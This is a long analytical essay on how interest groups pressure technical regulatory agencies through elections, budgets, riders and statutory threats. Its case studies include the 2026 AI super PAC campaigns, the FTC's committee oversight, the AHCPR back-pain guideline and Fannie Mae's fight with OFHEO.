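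Under this theory, a lower limit on donations weakens a group's threat, so the group may have to give more money to get less influence. Court rulings in 2010, including *Citizens United*, allowed unlimited spending on elections by groups that don't coordinate with candidates. Chamon and Kaplan expected the rulings to have the opposite effect, increasing interest groups' influence while large groups might spend less than before because the threat alone would be enough.

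Wolton (2016), in *Lobbying, Inside and Out*, reaches a similar conclusion about the spending figures. He separates inside lobbying, such as donations and meetings meant to shape a bill, from outside lobbying, such as advertising meant to help or block its passage. In his model, a politician decides how far to change a policy without knowing how strong each group is. She fears an advertising campaign by a strong opponent of the change, so she may write a weaker bill to avoid one. The opponent runs its campaign only if she refuses to compromise. A large public campaign against a bill therefore suggests that the group behind it failed to influence the bill's contents.

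Inside lobbying can mislead in other ways. Strong and weak opponents may spend the same amount, so the politician learns nothing from their spending. It then has no effect on the bill, even though her fear of a campaign does. Among supporters of the change, the weak groups may be the ones that spend. A politician who knows that a group is strong will write a bolder bill and expect the group to help defend it, so a weak group may spend money to show that it can't afford to help. In that case, the supporters who spend more on inside lobbying get less of what they want.

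Wolton also cites a 1999 survey that asked members of Congress and their staff to name the most powerful interest groups. Of the top 25, only 12 were among the 25 largest donors and only 4 among the 25 largest spenders on lobbying. Reputation among insiders is also an imperfect measure of power, but a researcher who looked only at spending would probably have missed many of these groups.

In Chamon and Kaplan's theory, candidates lose votes when they support an unpopular policy. A legislator who presses a technical agency usually loses very few votes, since hardly anyone follows the agency's work. A letter to a laboratory director or a skeptical question at a hearing might go unnoticed outside the agency. If the theory is right, even a modest threat should get a legislator to do either.

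### Showing strength to the agency itself

A company may not need to contact politicians about a dispute with an agency if the agency knows that it could. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. An agency deciding where to send its inspectors can't see directly which companies would contest a finding. Political spending is expensive, so it is a more believable signal than a warning in a meeting. In the equilibrium they describe, large donors comply with the rules less than small donors do, yet the agency monitors the large donors less.

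The model also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems will reduce their political spending. One plausible reason is that politicians would be reluctant to side with a company in obvious trouble, so the agency would have less to fear from a fight with it.

Gordon and Hafer tested both predictions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects American nuclear power plants. They compared its inspections of 63 privately operated plants with the political spending of the companies that owned them. They report strong evidence that the commission monitored the plants of big donors less, and qualified support for the prediction about visible problems. The sample has fewer than 63 independent cases because one parent company can own several plants. Company size could also distort the comparison, since a large company may donate more and also run its plants with more experienced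 staff, which would justify fewer inspections. Wolton notes that the model does not establish whether a company would choose to contest the agency's decision when the time came.

*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulation*, a later study of air pollution by Heitz, Wang and Wang, uses close elections to compare companies with and without political connections. This deals better with the problem of comparing different kinds of companies, because luck partly decides who wins a nearly tied race, so companies whose candidates won should otherwise be similar to those whose candidates lost. Connected and unconnected companies emitted similar amounts of regulated pollutants, and the Environmental Protection Agency investigated them equally often, but the connected ones faced less enforcement and lower penalties. The difference was larger when the politician could influence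 the regulators.

The agency in this study apparently investigated the company and then went easier on it, whereas the nuclear commission seems to have ignored problems. An agency that only tests and publishes has no penalties to reduce, so it would have to avoid conflict earlier. The study can't show whether politicians intervened or the agency only expected them to.

Acs and Coglianese look for influence even earlier, before an agency has published a proposed rule. According to The Regulatory Review, older studies usually compared proposed rules with final ones and found that business comments changed little. That comparison misses rules that an agency never proposed or that it proposed and then abandoned. Acs and Coglianese call the first loss a "chilling effect" and the second a "retreating effect." They found that agencies proposed fewer rules when business lobbying rose, and this chilling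 effect remained after they controlled for the presidential administration and other factors. It also held when they counted only the rules that agencies themselves considered significant, so the drop was not limited to minor rules.

*Influence by Intimidation* describes this as persuasion with political information instead of policy information. A company that sends engineers to explain why a standard would not work is giving policy information. If it keeps a team of lobbyists at the agency for years, it is also showing that it can afford to appeal to the politicians above the regulator. The same meeting can convey both kinds of information, which makes the statistics hard to interpret.

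The engineers may explain most of the result, since companies know more than regulators about their own costs and equipment. Hall and Deardorff (2006) offer another explanation that doesn't involve threats. They describe lobbying as a kind of matching grant, in which a group gives information, political intelligence and labor to legislators who already share its goals. On this view, groups give money to legislators who already agree with them, and a legislator who attacks an agency after meeting a lobbyist would have wanted to attack it anyway.

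The withdrawn rules are the best evidence that lobbying does more than inform agencies. A company that objects to a published proposal can put all its technical arguments in its written comments, which the agency receives even if the company has no lobbyists. Yet withdrawal was almost certain after the objecting companies had lobbied heavily. If only the arguments mattered, this earlier lobbying should have made less difference. But companies with large lobbying budgets may also write better comments, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. It would help to know whether agencies revived the proposals after the lobbying stopped, which they should not have done if they had withdrawn them on the merits.

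A group can threaten an agency through a politician whom it has only helped. In Hall and Deardorff's subsidy account, the legislator attacks the agency out of conviction, and nobody has threatened her. But the agency still learns that a company can bring a member of Congress into a dispute, and it may avoid the next dispute for that reason. The subsidy account is therefore more compatible with capture by threat than it first appears.

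### The AI super PACs

The campaign over AI regulation in the 2026 US elections is an unusually open example of these theories. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million behind it. Other backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. As a super PAC, the committee may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* described its stated goal as targeting candidates who introduce AI legislation and supporting those who favor minimal oversight.

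The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was the chief sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. In an essay for The Nation, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, he recalls learning on November 16, 2025, that the super PAC had made him its main enemy and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later it raised the figure to at least $10 million. According to Bores, its founders said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

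As in the model of reputation, the gain would come mainly from deterring other politicians. The organizers also had a recent example to follow. In 2024, Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that many people credit Fairshake with producing the most pro-crypto Congress ever.

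An interest group can punish a politician over something other than the policy it opposes. The advertisements against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use. Bores said he had left in 2019 because of the company's immigration work, and one of the super PAC's own backers had cofounded Palantir. Attacking Bores's AI law might well have helped him, since most voters wanted more regulation.

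Unlike the officials in the simpler models, Bores had rich allies. A competing network, Public First, supports stricter rules, and its largest known donor is Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported in September 2026 that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, and that Leading the Future had $125 million. Anthropic is itself an interest group, because it competes with OpenAI and would have to follow the rules it asks for. Chamon and Kaplan's model has only one group, so nobody can make up for what a candidate loses by refusing it. A second group with a similar amount of money can greatly weaken the threat.

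In the June primary, Leading the Future's network spent more than $8 million against Bores, somewhat less than it had promised. Groups on his side spent well over twice as much, including $15 million from Public First. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 35 percent to 39 percent. It is hard to say how much the attacks contributed, since Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind him. Transformer mentions an argument that the attacks helped Bores by making him better known. A March poll for Public First had him leading with 20 percent, while one for Leading the Future gave him 11 percent, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

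How well a defeat works as a threat may depend less on what caused it than on what other politicians believe caused it. The super PAC's success was limited in this respect too. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI camp. The super PAC did not claim much of a victory and issued a general statement about its priorities.

The general election in November made the threat look even weaker. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races still undecided, but many of the winners held safe seats and had little record on AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more. Public First spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written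 major state AI laws. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor such a law could now find evidence both for and against taking the threat seriously.

Leading the Future did worst in the races where it took risks. Its Republican arm and an allied group put over $4 million into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had expected to keep. Two Republican House candidates it had backed with more than $500,000 each, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED and the New York Times, adds that in September Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million. Brown, whose earlier defeat had served as the warning, won back a Senate seat in Ohio after a campaign that drew on voters' unease about data centers.

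These results fit the theories unevenly. Chamon and Kaplan would expect a special interest to back likely winners from both parties, and Leading the Future mostly did. Following Wolton, one could read the $8 million spent against Bores as the cost of a failed threat. The super PAC announced its campaign in November 2025, but Bores kept his position, and the governor signed the RAISE Act in December. If the money influenced anyone, it was legislators who never became targets, and their decisions don't appear in any spending record.

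There is little public evidence that legislators changed course. Bores claimed in his essay that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI, but he named no one and made the claim while asking for support. If the claim is true, the leaders may also have been worried about divisions in the party or preferred subjects that polled better. After the election, some Democrats took the opposite line. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* quotes Senator Ed Markey promising technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests for the paper. Representative Greg Casar wanted his party's new House majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. But both men already belonged to the party's left, so their statements are weak evidence about the cautious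 members whom the super PAC hoped to influence.

Voters had also become more hostile to AI during the year. By Election Day, two-thirds told exit pollsters that it would do society more harm than good. In Dal Bó and Di Tella's terms, the electoral reward for defying the industry had risen, so the industry needed a larger threat to offset it. That reward could shrink when public attention moves elsewhere. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and a smaller organization, Guardrails Alliance, has promised to oppose candidates the industry supports. Members of Congress may therefore face threats from both the industry and its opponents.

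The dispute between the super PACs was mostly about legislation, especially whether a single federal law should replace the states' own rules. It still affects technical agencies, because an agency under attack needs legislators willing to defend it. A member who has decided that AI is a politically dangerous subject can skip a hearing or decline to sign a letter. The agency would then have one fewer defender, though nobody would count the member's absence as a vote against it.

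## Threats to an agency's budget

An agency needs defenders most when Congress sets its budget. Most American agencies depend on a yearly grant of money, called an appropriation, and each one gives a hostile legislator a chance to hurt the agency.

### How an appropriation becomes a threat

The president proposes a budget, but Congress decides it. An agency first asks its own department for money. The department and the White House budget office revise the request, and the president sends Congress a proposal for the whole government, usually in February. Each chamber's appropriations committee splits the work among twelve subcommittees. The subcommittee responsible for an agency questions the agency's leaders at a hearing and drafts a bill. The full committee and the chamber vote on it, the House and Senate settle their differences, and the president signs or vetoes the result. NIST and the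 US AI Safety Institute within it depend on this process for their funding.

A subcommittee can't cut an agency's budget alone. If the House and Senate fail to agree on spending before the fiscal year begins on October 1, they usually pass a stopgap law that continues it at roughly the previous year's level. This helps an agency that has opponents in only one chamber. But a subcommittee can easily write a lower figure into a draft months before anyone knows whether the rest of Congress will agree.

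In the meantime the agency has to guess whether its subcommittee is hostile. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that oversight hearings get their force from an implicit threat of legislation, so a hearing can alarm an agency even if nobody mentions money. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its subcommittee is hostile. A hostile subcommittee would question the director harshly 80 percent of the time. A friendly one would do so 20 percent of the time, since its members also like voters to see them asking hard questions. After a harsh hearing, the agency should raise its estimate of the chance of hostility to 57 percent.

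A draft bill is stronger evidence, because its drafters have committed themselves to a number, but an agency still learns little from it about the other chamber. An agency with a budget of $100 million might see a House draft that abolishes it and judge that the Senate will almost certainly object. If it puts the chance of abolition at 10 percent, its expected loss is $10 million, the same as from a certain 10 percent cut. It will probably fear the draft more, because an agency can't recover from abolition the following year, and its best staff may start looking for other jobs as soon as the draft appears.

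Presidents can also threaten money that Congress has already approved. Under a 1974 law, the president may propose to cancel an appropriation, but Congress must pass a bill approving the cancellation within 45 days (Lawfare, *Trump Is Usurping Congress’s Power of the Purse*). The Trump administration proposed $9.4 billion in such cancellations in June 2025, and Congress approved most of them by the July deadline. Presidents also redirect money by less formal means. Kevin Angell compared appropriations with actual spending over several decades and found that presidents had long moved money toward their own preferences (reported in Grossmann 2025, *Who now directs spending*).

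Trump has also refused to spend some appropriations, and the affected parties have sued. According to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), lower courts were traditionally reluctant to intervene in such disputes but now do so, while the Supreme Court has so far mostly tried to send these cases to a specialized claims court. An agency therefore can't be sure it will get the money Congress appropriates for it.

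### When a cut also hurts the politician

Cutting the budget of an agency that does useful work also deprives legislators of that work. *The "Power of the Purse" and Its Implications for Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Ting 2001) models this dilemma. A legislature sets a budget, and an agency then chooses a policy that the legislature can't observe. The agency dislikes effort and has its own policy preferences, so it may do less than the budget allows and waste the rest. The legislature can audit the agency to recover unused money, and the interaction repeats. A legislature that wants the agency to do more than it wants to do has to choose between good policies with some waste and worse policies without it.

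Suppose each test costs a laboratory $1 million, and its managers will run ten tests a year only if they have a comfortable budget of $12 million. On a tight budget of $7 million, they run seven tests and waste nothing. A committee that values each test at $2 million gains $8 million from the comfortable budget (20 minus 12) and $7 million from the tight one (14 minus 7). It would therefore lose by carrying out a threat to cut the budget, and the managers may well know this. A committee that values each test at $1.5 million gains $3 million from the comfortable budget and $3.5 million from the tight one, so it would cut the budget.

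A legislator who sides with a company embarrassed by the laboratory's tests may place no value on them or want fewer of them. She would then want to cut the laboratory's budget even if the cut never changed its behavior, so its managers have good reason to believe her threat.

The political scientist Terry Moe pointed out in 1987 that cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly leaves it even less able to enforce that law. A threat to cut the budget is therefore much better at making an agency do less than at making it do more, which suits interest groups that want leniency. Groups that want stricter enforcement have to use another kind of pressure or persuade Congress to offer the agency more money.

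Legislators often value some of an agency's work and dislike the rest. In 1953 the Bureau of Standards could point to its weapons program, which nobody wanted to lose in a dispute over a battery additive. An agency with a single controversial function has no such protection. Legislators can also cut funding for one program, although the agency may protect that program by moving money and staff from others.

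### Budgets as signals

A small cut can also affect an agency by changing what it expects to happen next. In *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, Carpenter (1996) concluded that presidents and committees control regulators mainly through the signals that budget shifts send, and much less by limiting their total resources. He also found that hierarchy slows an agency's response, which makes the budget a less effective means of control.

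A simple example reproduces this slowness, though it is not Carpenter's model. Suppose a budget falls from 100 to 90 and stays there for two years. Each year the director moves her expectation halfway toward the actual budget, so she expects 95 after one year and 92.5 after two. A field office can't see the budget debate, so each year it moves its expectation halfway toward hers, reaching 97.5 after one year and 95 after two. The office therefore takes twice as long as the director to absorb half the cut, and Congress may have restored the money by then.

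If Carpenter is right, an interest group may not need a large cut, since a modest one can show the agency where its superiors stand. The delay in agencies' responses suggests that small offices will respond fastest, because their leaders hear the complaints themselves and can stop a project the same week. Carpenter also found that executive branch agencies responded more strongly after 1970, which he attributes to reforms of executive oversight. An agency's response to a budget signal therefore depends partly on how closely the White House oversees it.

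### The Federal Trade Commission and its committee

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which used the bureau's test results in the AD-X2 affair, later became the main test case in a dispute about whether Congress controls agencies at all. James Q. Wilson and others thought that regulatory commissions had substantial autonomy. Scholars on his side pointed out that Congress rarely held oversight hearings, gave little attention to most budgets and appointments, and often knew little about what agencies were doing.

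Weingast and Moran replied in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that firm congressional control would also produce few hearings. In their theory, appropriations subcommittees reward agencies that serve their members' constituents, committee staff watch the agencies informally, and Congress saves hearings and investigations for agencies that depart from what its members want. The better this system works, the less often Congress has to punish an agency, so counting hearings can't show whether Congress is in control.

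Weingast and Moran tested the theory on the FTC's choice of cases and published the full analysis in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). The commission enforces many laws and can't pursue every violation. If Congress controls the FTC, it should bring more cases under new consumer laws when its Senate oversight subcommittee is full of consumer activists, and fewer under older laws, such as the labeling rules for fur, wool and textiles or the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses.

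Weingast and Moran measured senators' preferences by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group, gives members of Congress. The scores alone correctly predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. From 1964 to 1976, higher scores among subcommittee members were associated with a larger share of cases under the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit, and with smaller shares of textile and Robinson-Patman cases. The chairman's own score had an additional effect in the same direction on the share of lending cases.

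According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, an anonymous set of student notes, the study used a logit model, a standard method for outcomes that are shares or probabilities, in which each point on the rating multiplies the odds of an outcome by a fixed factor. If, hypothetically, lending cases were 20 percent of the caseload and each point lost lowered their odds by 3 percent, a fall of 31 points would reduce their share to about 9 percent.

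The subcommittee's average score did fall that much, from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. Almost all of the subcommittee's members had left after the 1976 election, and only two of the six senators on the new, smaller panel had served on the old one. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings on the FTC, and over the next two years Congress stopped several of the agency's best-known projects, including proposed limits on advertising to children. Critics thought the FTC had ignored Congress for a decade, but Weingast and Moran thought it had served its old committee faithfully and couldn't adjust quickly enough to the new one. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had himself been the Senate Commerce Committee's chief of staff.

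This account is persuasive about where the FTC's projects came from, since members of the old subcommittee had already held hearings on many of them. The statistics are harder to interpret. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act only in 1968, so the share of cases under it had to rise from zero. Congress may also have steered the commission by passing laws, without threats. The senators in the study sat on an oversight subcommittee and did not write the FTC's budget, so even if the commission followed their wishes closely, it may not have done so from fear of losing money.

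### Why the absence of cuts proves little

Moe attacked both the theory and the evidence. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, another set of unsigned notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, he argued that the theory shows how Congress could control an agency but not that it does. Legislators have little reason to correct an agency unless voters or groups at home care about it, so agencies that get little political attention may have a lot of freedom. Changing a budget or passing a law takes agreement among many people, and the president appoints the agency's leaders. An agency also has to satisfy the White House, several committees and its own staff, whose wishes may conflict.

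Moe also thought Weingast and Moran had the FTC's history wrong. For years politicians had used the commission mainly to give jobs to their supporters and expected little from it. After a critical report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two chairmen in a row who fired the political appointees and turned the agency toward consumer protection. Congress mostly went along, though many members disliked losing the jobs. If Moe is right, the commission's caseload and the senators' scores moved together partly because both followed national enthusiasm for consumer protection. The journal that had published Weingast and Moran's study also published criticism of it, and they replied in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986).

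The dispute is an example of observational equivalence, in which two opposite explanations predict the same observations. An agency that fully obeys its superiors gives them no reason to hold hearings, cut its budget or dismiss anyone. An agency that does as it likes may also go unpunished, because its superiors don't care or can't agree on a response. An essay published by AIER, a free-market research institute, defends the congressional side with a comparison to nuclear weapons, which influence governments although nobody has used one in war since August 1945. The comparison helps show how an unused threat can work, but historians of nuclear deterrence can also consult war plans and diplomatic records, while the absence of budget cuts may be the only evidence available about an agency.

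A change of superior for unrelated reasons would be more informative. If a committee chair loses an election over farm prices and, before the new chair has held a hearing, an agency abandons projects he dislikes, the agency is probably responding to him. The turnover of 1977 came close to such an experiment, but it fits both theories. An obedient agency with years of cases under way would have changed course slowly, as Carpenter's findings about hierarchy suggest, and an independent agency that had merely agreed with its old committee would have carried on until Congress stopped it. The investigations that the FTC opened after 1977 would distinguish the theories better than the old ones it continued, because opening a case requires a new decision.

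Researchers could also compare programs within one agency that depend on different subcommittees, or compare programs that need an annual appropriation with those that have their own revenue. Either comparison would help rule out a change in national opinion as the cause, since that should affect all the programs. For a single case, the best evidence is usually an internal record, such as a memo canceling a study because a committee's staff called, but few agencies write or publish such memos.

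### The back-pain guideline

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) had its budget cut. Congress created the agency in 1989 to study which medical treatments work and to sponsor guidelines for doctors. In December 1994 it published a guideline on acute low back pain. The expert panel that wrote the guideline found that most patients recover within about a month without special treatment, and that surgery helps only a small minority.

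Spine surgeons had already been fighting the agency over research it had funded on back surgery. The research found little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae. The surgeons' professional society called the work biased, and a surgeon founded an advocacy group that lobbied Congress to abolish the agency. A manufacturer of screws for fusion operations went to court to stop the guideline. Like Ritchie, the surgeons could appeal to politicians who had just taken power. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and were looking for programs to eliminate.

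In 1995 the House voted for a budget with no money for the agency. The Senate was more sympathetic, and the agency survived with about $125 million for 1996, down from roughly $160 million. In 1996 it ended its guideline program. It then began paying outside centers to review the evidence on treatments, and left medical societies and insurers to turn the reviews into recommendations. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy".

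The agency's budget was cut and its conduct changed, but the surgeons' role in the cut is partly an inference. Their campaign is well known, and they named the guideline as a grievance. But many Republicans also associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health plan and would have wanted to cut its budget anyway. The evidence that the cut led the agency to stop producing guidelines is stronger, because of the timing and because the guideline program had made the agency's enemies. Still, the agency might have stopped anyway, since guidelines were expensive and medical societies were already writing their own.

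The agency retreated in the way the models predict. It kept its research but stopped telling doctors what to do, which was the work that took patients away from surgeons. Nobody had to make it falsify a finding. The House's vote to abolish the agency probably mattered more than the money it lost, because the vote showed how close the agency had come to closing. That fits Carpenter's view of budgets as signals, although an agency that loses a fifth of its money also has to drop some of its work.

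### Fannie Mae and its regulator

Fannie Mae, a huge mortgage company with a federal charter, tried to use the budget against the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which supervised the finances of Fannie Mae and its rival Freddie Mac. The two companies paid for OFHEO through fees, but it could collect and spend only what Congress approved each year. A budget cut would therefore have saved the companies money without saving taxpayers any.

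In 2003 OFHEO began a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounting. According to *Fannie Mae Facade*, OFHEO's official summary of the results, Fannie Mae's senior managers directed the company's lobbyists to use their ties to congressional staff against the examination. The lobbyists were to get Congress to request an investigation of OFHEO by the housing department's inspector general, and to get a clause into a spending bill that would reduce OFHEO's funding until its director, Armando Falcon, was replaced.

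The clause does not appear to have become law, and OFHEO finished the examination. In May 2006 OFHEO (2006) announced that Fannie Mae would pay $400 million to settle with OFHEO and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It reported that employees had manipulated earnings from 1998 to 2004 to trigger executive bonuses. OFHEO's *2006 Performance and Accountability Report* adds that Fannie Mae had to make corrections in 81 areas and both companies had to limit the growth of their portfolios.

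OFHEO's budget was apparently not cut, and the agency did not back down. OFHEO was describing an attack on itself, so it had a reason to make Fannie Mae look bad. But it could examine the company's internal records, so its account is much better evidence of a threat than a pattern in donations. The accounting findings probably helped OFHEO survive. It published the first of them in September 2004, and in December the SEC's chief accountant confirmed that Fannie Mae had broken accounting rules. The company's chief executive, Franklin Raines, left that month, before Falcon did. After that, few legislators would have wanted to be seen punishing the company's regulator.

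The failed threat of 2004 is weaker evidence about the years before it. According to OFHEO's full report, Fannie Mae's managers aimed to make the agency so dependent on the company for information and expertise that the company would in effect regulate itself. The manipulation began in 1998, and OFHEO missed it for about five years. Its examiners may have lacked the staff and skill to find it, perhaps because Congress had kept their budget small. They may also have avoided looking closely at a company with so many friends in Congress. Either problem would have led OFHEO to leave the company alone, so its inaction is not clear evidence of intimidation.

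## Threats to an agency's mandate

An agency can keep its full budget and still lose permission to do work that an interest group dislikes. Politicians can narrow its mandate in several ways, which differ mainly in how many people have to agree.

### From one order to an act of Congress

Stopping a publication takes the fewest people. In 1953 an assistant secretary of commerce stopped one at the Bureau of Standards with a single order. A department head can also move staff or functions between offices, unless a statute assigns the work to a particular office. The president can change the rules for many agencies at once by executive order, as Ronald Reagan did in 1981 when he made executive agencies send their major regulations to the White House budget office for review. An executive order can't contradict a statute, and the next president can revoke it.

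A new statute takes far more agreement. Like a spending law, it usually has to get through committee, both chambers and the president, whose veto Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress once had a shortcut called the legislative veto, a clause that let one or both chambers annul an agency's decision without the president's approval. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983 (Bershteyn 2004, *An Article I, Section 7 Perspective on Administrative Law Remedies*).

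The nearest substitute is now the rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to use money for a stated purpose. A rider needs the same votes and signature as any other law, but most of the people who approve it are voting to keep the government open and may not care about the clause.

A department head can abolish an office whose only legal basis is a memorandum. An agency created by statute has more legal protection, but Congress can stop funding it without changing the statute.

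### When a committee can block bills

The political scientists John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan modeled the threat of a new statute in *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (1990). In their model, the agency first sets a policy. A committee then decides whether to send the full chamber, or floor, a bill to replace that policy. If the committee sends a bill, the floor can amend it freely.

In a simple example, policies lie on a line from 0 (lax) to 100 (strict), and everyone prefers the policy closest to their own position. The agency wants 80, the committee 60 and the floor 40. If the committee released a bill, the floor would amend it to 40, so the committee is choosing between 40 and the agency's policy. Both 40 and 80 are 20 points from the committee's position, so it gains nothing from a bill, and the agency can set 80.

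Suppose an interest group persuades the committee to want 50. A policy of 80 is 30 points from that and 40 is only 10, so the committee would release a bill. To prevent this, the agency retreats to 60, which is also 10 points from the committee's position. The group has moved the agency 20 points by moving the committee 10. The floor has not changed its mind and nobody has introduced a bill, so the record contains no sign of the group's influence. This is another source of the observational equivalence that was a problem in the studies of the Federal Trade Commission.

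The strictest policy the agency can safely set is the one that leaves the committee indifferent:

limit = (2 × committee's position) − floor's position.

The rule holds as long as the committee stands between the floor and the agency. The table applies it to a few other cases.

| Committee wants | Floor wants | Strictest safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 30 | 70 |
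| 40 or less | 40 | 40 |

In the third row, the agency can be stricter when the floor becomes more lenient, because the committee is more afraid of what the floor would do to a bill. A group that lobbied the whole chamber and neglected the committee could therefore make its own position worse. The last row shows the limit of winning over the committee. Once the committee wants 40 or less, it will release a bill against anything stricter than 40, but the floor will not go below 40.

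An agency with modest aims may not react to pressure. If the agency in the first row wanted 65 instead of 80, the group would have to move the committee from 60 to below 52.5 before the agency had any reason to retreat. Researchers studying such an agency would find that changes in Congress had no effect on it, although a larger change would have had one.

Weingast and Moran's Senate figures give a rough idea of how sudden the effect could be. Suppose senators' liberal ratings stood for positions on this line. In 1977 the subcommittee averaged 57 and the Senate 46, so an activist trade commission could have gone as far as 68. By 1979 the averages were 26 and 38, and the commission could expect Congress to override anything above 38. Its limit would have fallen by 30 points while the Senate moved by 8. The exact numbers mean little, because the ratings measure general ideology and the exercise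 ignores the House. But the example shows how a small change in the whole chamber could put an agency in serious trouble.

### What the model leaves out

Models like this assume that one line can represent the whole dispute and that everyone knows what everyone else wants. The version above also assumes that releasing a bill takes the committee no effort. If the committee disliked that effort as much as a 5-point move away from its preferred policy, the agency facing a committee at 50 could set 65 instead of 60.

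Uncertainty can work against the agency. Suppose it thinks the committee is equally likely to still want 60 or to have moved to 50. If it sets 80, it ends up with either 80 or 40, an average of 60. If it sets 60, it gets 60 for certain. A cautious agency would choose 60, even though the committee may not have moved. An interest group might therefore get what it wants by making the agency doubt the committee's support.

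The basic version also has no president. Bershteyn describes a model by William Eskridge and John Ferejohn in which the president sides with the agency and vetoes any bill against it. The agency can then go as far as the position of the legislator whose vote would decide a veto override. In the example with the committee at 50, suppose this legislator wants 65. She will not vote to replace 65 with anything laxer, so the agency can set 65 instead of 60. If more than a third of either chamber wants at least 80, the agency can go back to 80. The model also implies that an agency loses most of its protection from Congress when the president turns against it.

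Shipan (2004), in *Regulatory Regimes, Agency Actions, and the Conditional Nature of Congressional Influence*, tested a later version of the model on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using the number of investigations it carried out over several decades. According to Wikisum's *Shipan*, another set of unsigned student notes, in years when the committee's preferences lay between those of the agency and the floor, the FDA carried out more investigations when the committee was more liberal and fewer when the floor was more liberal. These opposite effects are the best evidence for the model, because a change in national opinion should have pushed the committee, the floor and the FDA in the same direction. Such a change could have explained Weingast and Moran's results.

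The rest of the evidence is weaker. When the committee was supposed to shield the agency completely, the president's views should have predicted the agency's actions, but they predicted them only weakly. The number of investigations is also a doubtful measure of how strict the FDA was, and the statistical analysis based on the model fitted the data no better than a plain regression.

### Riders

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (2014), a proper rider restricts what an agency may spend money on without changing existing law. The agency keeps its legal power but can't pay anyone to use it. Another of the Service's reports, *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions*, found several kinds of restriction in the main spending law for 2008. Some stopped an agency from finishing a particular rule,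 while others kept it from regulating in a whole area, blocked enforcement, or made it wait until it had met some condition.

A rider weakens two of the agency's protections in the model. Members can add a rider to a spending bill on the floor, so a friendly oversight committee can't always keep it from coming to a vote. The president can veto the rider only by vetoing the whole spending bill. Bershteyn argues that, for this reason, riders on must-pass bills tilt the balance too far toward Congress.

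He has in mind riders that write a new policy, though. A rider that only withholds money leaves the old policy in place, so its threat to the agency depends on what that policy was. If it was 20, a floor that wants 40 would rather keep it than accept the agency's 80, and the agency would have to offer 60 to avoid a rider. If it was 0, the floor would be no better off with a rider, and the agency could keep 80. Such a rider is therefore most threatening when legislators would accept the agency doing nothing. For a laboratory that tests products, doing nothing means publishing no report, which is usually what the manufacturer wants.

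The best evidence on how Congress uses riders comes from *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (MacDonald 2010), which examined the riders in bills from 1993 to 2002 and those that blocked regulatory actions from 1989 to 2009. Congress used more riders when its majorities disagreed with the president, which is consistent with the idea that riders offset the president's greater control over agencies.

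*Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (MacDonald, 2013) followed 105 riders against regulations from year to year. A rider expires with the spending law that contains it, so Congress has to renew it every year. Half lasted two years or less, but one that blocked a rule on who could use the Indian Health Service was in force from 1988 until at least 2009. Riders created under divided government had a 40 to 72 percent higher risk of lapsing each year once one party controlled both Congress and the White House. The paper found only weak evidence that riders survived longer if government stayed divided. Riders against independent regulatory commissions were more than 80 percent less likely to lapse in a given year, perhaps because even a friendly president has trouble directing a commission.

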